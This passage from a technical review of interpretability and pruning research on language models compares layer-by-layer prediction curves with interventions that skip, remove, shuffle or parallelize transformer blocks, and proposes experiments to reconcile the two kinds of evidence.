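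Much of the evidence that late layers add little also comes from measuring something other than the next-token prediction. Csordás and colleagues, for example, found that skipping late blocks in Llama 3.1 70B barely affected later blocks but still mattered to the output. In many protein models, the late layers add little to performance on the mutation test even though they still change the output distribution.

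The mix of tokens probably also affects the shape of a curve. If determiners settle around layer 5 and nouns around layer 20, more of the improvement will happen in the early layers when a text has more determiners. But the subject of the text made little difference to He and Su's measure in GPT-1. They found nearly the same straight line for medical, legal and political text, with correlations of −0.990, −0.995 and −0.998. The unclear results with RedPajama show that other properties of the text can matter.

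Differences between model families can't fully explain why the two conclusions differ, because He and Su included Llama 3 8B, a smaller relative of the model that Csordás and colleagues studied. Family does matter in some cases, such as ESM3. Training also matters. Kapl and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which grown models relied more on their later layers. He and Su's law did not appear in T5, an encoder-decoder model, and was noisy in BERT and RoBERTa, which were trained to fill in missing words.

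A direct test would apply both measures to the same model and text. A researcher could train a new head at each depth of GPT-2 Small, from 0 to 12, for a total of 13 heads and about 500 million weights. They could plot the heads' cross-entropy on held-out text beside He and Su's residual, then repeat both measurements with a shuffled vocabulary. If the target explains the conflict, shuffling should change the residual curve but not the cross-entropy curve.

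### Models and sizes missing from the table

Apart from Pan and colleagues' exits on a 70-billion-parameter model, the text curves in the table stop at 14 billion parameters, partly for practical reasons. He and Su used the largest version of each model that would run on two 48-gigabyte GPUs. New output heads at all 81 depths of Llama 2 70B would have about 21 billion weights in total, though eight or ten depths would be enough for a first comparison with the smaller models.

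The table also has no text model with a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward weights. Most of the strongest open models now have this design, and it may change the curve. ProGen3, a protein model of this kind, improved more steadily over its layers on the mutation test than ProGen2 did. The table also lacks decoders with several parallel residual streams, such as DeepSeek-V4. Models trained to reason at length before answering are missing too, and *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* leaves them to future work. Outside researchers can't run the method on closed models because they have no access to the hidden states.

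## Checking the curve by removing or altering blocks

A fresh head that predicts well at depth 20 may rely on a pattern that the blocks above don't use or that they overwrite. A block can also leave the curve flat and still be necessary, like block 1 in the XOR example. To tell these cases apart, researchers alter the full model and measure how its output changes.

### Erasing the directions that a readout relies on

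Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens reads features that the model also uses:

1. They chose a depth and a direction v in the hidden state, and erased v by setting the hidden state's component along it to its average over a large text.
2. They measured the direction's influence on the lens f, which is the average KL divergence between its predictions before and after the erasure: σ(v; f) = E[KL(f(h) ‖ f(erase(h, v)))].
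3. They searched for the most influential direction, then for the most influential one at right angles to it, and so on.
4. They erased each of these directions in the model itself, ran the remaining blocks and measured how much the final prediction changed.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, each direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. No direction with a large effect on the lens had a small effect on the model. The model was more sensitive than the lens, since even the least influential directions changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits.

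They also checked whether the same change affects the lens's and the model's predictions in the same way. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the content of the ten most influential directions with content from another text, then compared the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's probabilities. The changes were more alike at later layers, and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. A readout from an early layer is therefore a less reliable guide to what the model does with the same features.

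Setting the value along a direction to its average is safer than setting it to zero. Suppose one coordinate lies between 49 and 51 at every token. It carries almost no information, but setting it to 0 would give the later blocks an input unlike any they were trained on. The predictions might get much worse, which would make the coordinate look important.

These results may not apply to fresh heads. A tuned lens keeps the original head and learns to match the full model's output, and both make agreement more likely. A fresh head trained on true next tokens has neither constraint, so the test has to be repeated. The singular vectors of its matrix U_k are a good first set of directions to test because they take little compute to find. Erasing random directions with similar variance provides a baseline, because removing any large part of the hidden state may do some damage.

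### Skipping one block

Skipping block s means passing its input on unchanged, so that h_s = h_(s−1), and running all the other blocks and the original head as usual. This requires no training. The increase in loss measures how much removing that block worsens the model's predictions.

When Belrose and colleagues skipped the 32 blocks of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, only the first proved crucial. Skipping any other block barely raised perplexity. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighboring ones. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy without fine-tuning, and models with more layers were more robust.

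Csordás and colleagues used skipping to find out whether later blocks build on earlier ones. They ran a prompt through Llama 3.1 70B normally, ran it again without block s, and computed how much the update from each later block changed:

‖F_j(h̄_j) − F_j(h_j)‖ / ‖F_j(h_j)‖,

where h̄_j is the hidden state in the second run. They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, because a model might need some blocks only rarely. This is the experiment in which skipping a block in the second half barely changed later blocks but still changed the output.

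In a variant, they skipped the block only for tokens up to a randomly chosen one and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping blocks in the second half hardly affected these later tokens, except for a few blocks at the very top. The depth curve doesn't credit blocks for work done for later tokens, but in this model that seems to affect mainly the first half.

They also replaced a single token's hidden state with an average one, at one depth at a time, to see how deep into the model that token still mattered. In an arithmetic problem given to Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the model and hardly mattered after that. In the 70B model, the logit lens began to approach the final prediction at about the depth where blocks stopped affecting later tokens. These readout and intervention results both fit an account in which the first half of the model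 gathers information and the second half refines the prediction.

The two studies seem to disagree about late blocks, which were nearly dispensable in Pythia but as important to the output as earlier ones in Llama. Differences in what the studies measured could explain much of this. Perplexity averages over a whole text, so a block that is vital for only one token in a thousand has little effect on it, but that block would stand out in a search for the largest effect. An increase of a few hundredths of a nat is also hard to see on a plot scaled to fit the first block's much larger increase.

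### Removing a run of blocks and healing the rest

Skipping blocks one at a time doesn't show whether a model can do without many of them at once. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed whole runs of n neighboring blocks. To choose a run, they compared the hidden state before it with the one after it, at the last token of each text:

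d = (1/π) arccos( h_k · h_(k+n) / (‖h_k‖ ‖h_(k+n)‖) ).

The distance is 0 if the two states point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. The researchers removed the run of blocks with the smallest average distance and joined the remaining blocks. They then healed the model by training small added matrices on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text, leaving the original weights fixed.

As blocks were removed, accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat at first and then fell sharply to the level of guessing. The drop came after the removal of 45% to 55% of the blocks in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models. Llama-2-70B could lose roughly half of its 80 blocks before the drop.

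After healing, cross-entropy rose slowly and steadily as more blocks were removed, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. A depth curve in nats could therefore stay smooth at the depth where a model loses the ability to answer questions. The loss was already rising while MMLU accuracy was flat, so the flat stretch doesn't mean that the removed blocks had no effect.

Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule, close to truncation, that removes the deepest blocks but keeps the last one. Without healing, the loss increased rapidly after even a few removals, but healing brought the results nearly level with those from runs where the blocks were carefully chosen. They conclude that healing repairs the mismatch where the blocks were cut out and doesn't teach the model new knowledge. That is plausible for MMLU but less certain for the loss, since they healed the models on the same kind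 of web text that they used to measure it.

A block that changes the hidden state only slightly may still be necessary. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, ranked the blocks of Qwen3-8B by a similar measure. With text from books, the first three candidates for removal were blocks 20, 17 and 21 (counting from 0). With competition math problems, they were blocks 2, 3 and 1. Block 2 was also the first candidate with math text in s1.1-7B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But when Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed only that block from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, performance dropped sharply and the output became repetitive. Fine-tuning may have changed the block's role, but more likely the block makes a small update that later blocks depend on.

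### Shuffling blocks and running them in parallel

Another kind of test keeps every block but changes which blocks receive which outputs. Normally, two neighboring blocks compute

h_(k+2) = h_k + F_k(h_k) + F_(k+1)(h_k + F_k(h_k)).

If they run in parallel, both receive the same input:

h_(k+2) ≈ h_k + F_k(h_k) + F_(k+1)(h_k).

When two successive blocks run in parallel, both updates still reach the rest of the model, but the upper block no longer receives what the lower one added. Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, tried this and other changes on Llama 2 7B, which has 32 blocks, without retraining it.

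| Change | Perplexity | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | – |
| Blocks 15 to 25 in random order | 9.1 | 0.38 nats |
| Blocks 17 to 27 all in parallel | 9.3 | 0.41 nats |
| Blocks 4 to 29 in parallel pairs | 9.1 | 0.38 nats |

The last change covers 13 pairs and reduces the sequential steps from 32 to 19, increasing the loss by an average of about 0.03 nats per pair. Most blocks in this range evidently don't depend much on their immediate neighbor. They still contribute, because removing only a few blocks damaged the model. Order mattered much more at the ends, where shuffling the early blocks or the last two raised perplexity significantly.

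The total increase of 0.38 nats isn't negligible, since it lowers the geometric mean of the correct token's probability by about a third. Calvo González and colleagues use parallel pairs to generate text about 1.2 times as fast, and the drop in quality may be acceptable for that purpose.

The result is a reason not to attribute changes in a depth curve to single blocks in the middle of a model. If two neighboring blocks are nearly interchangeable and their updates overlap, the curve attributes the overlap to whichever block comes first. The curve is then better evidence about several consecutive blocks together than about any one of them.

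### Why the curve and the interventions can disagree

The first block was crucial in the skipping experiments on Pythia 6.9B, and it also stood out in Balogh's tuned-lens curve for GPT-2 Small. For later blocks, the two methods give different results. The tuned lens's predictions improve fairly smoothly with depth in the Pythia models, yet skipping almost any single block in Pythia 6.9B does little harm.

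Truncation removes all the later blocks but lets a new head adapt to what remains, while skipping removes one block and lets nothing adapt. Skipping block s changes the final hidden state by

−F_(s−1)(h_(s−1)) + Σ [F_j(h̄_j) − F_j(h_j)], summed over j from s to N − 1.

The term before the sum is the skipped block's own update. The sum is the resulting change in the later blocks' updates, which can add to the damage or undo part of it.

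Suppose block 3 writes the answer into an empty coordinate, and block 7 writes it there only if the coordinate is still empty. The depth curve shows the whole improvement at block 3. Skipping either block alone doesn't change the final predictions, but skipping both removes the whole improvement. The effects of single skips therefore can't be added up to give the blocks' total contribution.

When a block is skipped, later blocks may compensate by producing different updates. To measure this, one can run the full model and subtract only that block's update from the final hidden state, leaving the later updates unchanged. If this harms the prediction more than skipping the block does, the later blocks were compensating. Gromov and colleagues justify removing blocks by noting that the final state is a sum of many updates, but this argument alone doesn't show whether the other blocks compensate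 or the removed ones contributed little.

Skipping a block can also exaggerate its importance if later blocks depend on its average update. As with single directions, replacing the update with its average instead of zero removes this effect.

### Scoring fixed text and generating freely

A depth curve measures how well a truncated model predicts each token of existing text. If the model gets one token wrong, it still receives the correct token before predicting the next, whereas a model writing freely receives its own mistakes as input.

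Suppose that each generated token has a 0.1% chance of being a mistake that ruins the answer. A 10-token answer then survives 99% of the time and a 1,000-token answer 37% of the time. If removing some blocks doubles the rate to 0.2%, the figures become 98% and 14%. The short answers hardly reveal the damage. (This assumes that the model never notices and corrects a mistake, which reasoning models sometimes do.)

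A small change in probabilities can be enough to start such a chain. If the correct token falls from 0.40 to 0.35 while a wrong one rises from 0.35 to 0.40, the loss grows by only 0.13 nats, but a model that always picks the most likely token now writes the wrong one. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, found many near misses of this kind after setting half of the individual weights in Qwen3-8B to zero while keeping all the blocks. Of the Swahili questions that the original model could answer both unaided and from a list of options, the pruned model could answer 39% only from the list. In English, the share was 12%. Across languages, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 in these cases. Accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when the model always picked the most likely token, but the chance that at least one of ten random samples was right fell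 by only 0.7 points.

Having models generate their answers also changes which blocks look important. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed blocks from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested them on MMLU. Only the first few blocks seemed critical when they compared the probabilities of the given options, but removing middle and deeper blocks also lowered scores substantially when the models had to write their answers. Some of those drops may come from answers in the wrong format. The questions were the same, so the scoring method must explain the difference.

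Removing blocks harms long reasoning most. Wang and colleagues removed one or two of the 36 blocks in Qwen3-8B, using three different methods, and let the model reason for up to 8,192 tokens on 30 problems from AIME, a difficult math competition. Averaged over the methods, the model solved 45% of the problems with one block missing and 15% with two. Its MMLU score declined only gradually as they removed more blocks. With the method that ranks blocks by similarity, the share of answers stuck in verbatim loops rose from 10% in the original model to 40% with one block missing and 100% with two.

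Fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions nearly eliminated the loops but didn't restore the original accuracy, so the loops didn't account for all of the loss. The size of the remaining damage is uncertain, because Qwen3-8B, with two late blocks removed and a lighter form of fine-tuning, solved between 6 and 17 of the 30 problems depending on the learning rate. Thirty problems are also too few to measure small differences between blocks.

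Other pruned reasoning models show similar symptoms. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) reports that two methods that choose which blocks to skip during generation failed at 20% pruning, where the output could become repetitive and incoherent until it reached the length limit. In *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long--Short Contrastive Pruning* (2026), a pruned model lost only 1.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but its reasoning became twice as long. On AIME it lost 14.0 points. Accuracy on easy problems can therefore hide damage that shows up in answer length.

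Accumulating errors can't explain all of the lost accuracy, however. Shrestha and colleagues asked pruned models for only the first token of the answer to problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, so errors could not build up from one token to the next. Removing a quarter of the blocks from models of three families lowered average accuracy from 72.5% to 29%, and fine-tuning on the original models' answers raised it only to 51.1%. In a longer problem, one pruned model first computed 32 × 6 as 364 instead of 192, then carried the wrong number into the next step, which made the final answer worse.

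Gromov and colleagues found further evidence that the effect of pruning depends on the type of task as well as the length of the answer. Llama-2-70B was fairly robust to pruning on MMLU even when it had to write out its reasoning, although it scored only about 43% in that format before pruning, compared with 69% without written reasoning. Any amount of pruning made it worse on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a common-sense test that requires no generation.

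Two tests on the same problems can distinguish lost computation from accumulating errors. In the first, the altered model predicts each token of a correct written solution, given the correct preceding tokens. In the second, it writes its own solution. If its predictions are poor in the first test, the model has lost something it needs for single steps. If they are nearly as good as the original model's but its own solutions are wrong, small errors are probably accumulating. The same tests work for a truncated model with a retrained output head.

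### Pairing a depth curve with an intervention

Skipping single blocks is the cheapest intervention to add to a depth curve:

1. Train the heads and calculate each block's drop in the curve, L(s − 1) − L(s), on held-out text.
2. On the same text, skip each block s in the full model and record how much the loss exceeds L_orig(N). Repeat this with the block's average update in place of zero. For a 32-block model, this takes about 65 passes over the text and no training.
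3. Record the 99th percentile of the increase over tokens as well as the average, so that blocks with rare but large effects remain visible.
4. Plot the drops and the skipping costs against block number, and follow up where they differ.

| Drop in the curve | Cost of skipping | Possible explanation | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The block adds something readable that the model also uses | Erase the directions that the fresh head relies on |
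| Large | Small | Later blocks replace the lost work, or don't use it | Skip the block together with later ones |
| Small | Large | The block prepares information for later blocks or later tokens | Skip it only at earlier tokens and measure the later ones |
| Small | Small | The block may be dispensable on this text | Remove the whole stretch and test free generation |

Even a large drop with a large skipping cost doesn't prove that the head and the model use the same information, so that case needs the erasure test.

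To support a claim that a stretch of blocks is unnecessary, a study should remove the stretch, heal the model with further training, and give the full model the same extra training. Removing an equally long stretch elsewhere shows whether the chosen blocks are more dispensable than others. The tests should include problems whose answers take hundreds of tokens to write, because multiple-choice scores can stay level after the model has lost the ability to solve such problems.
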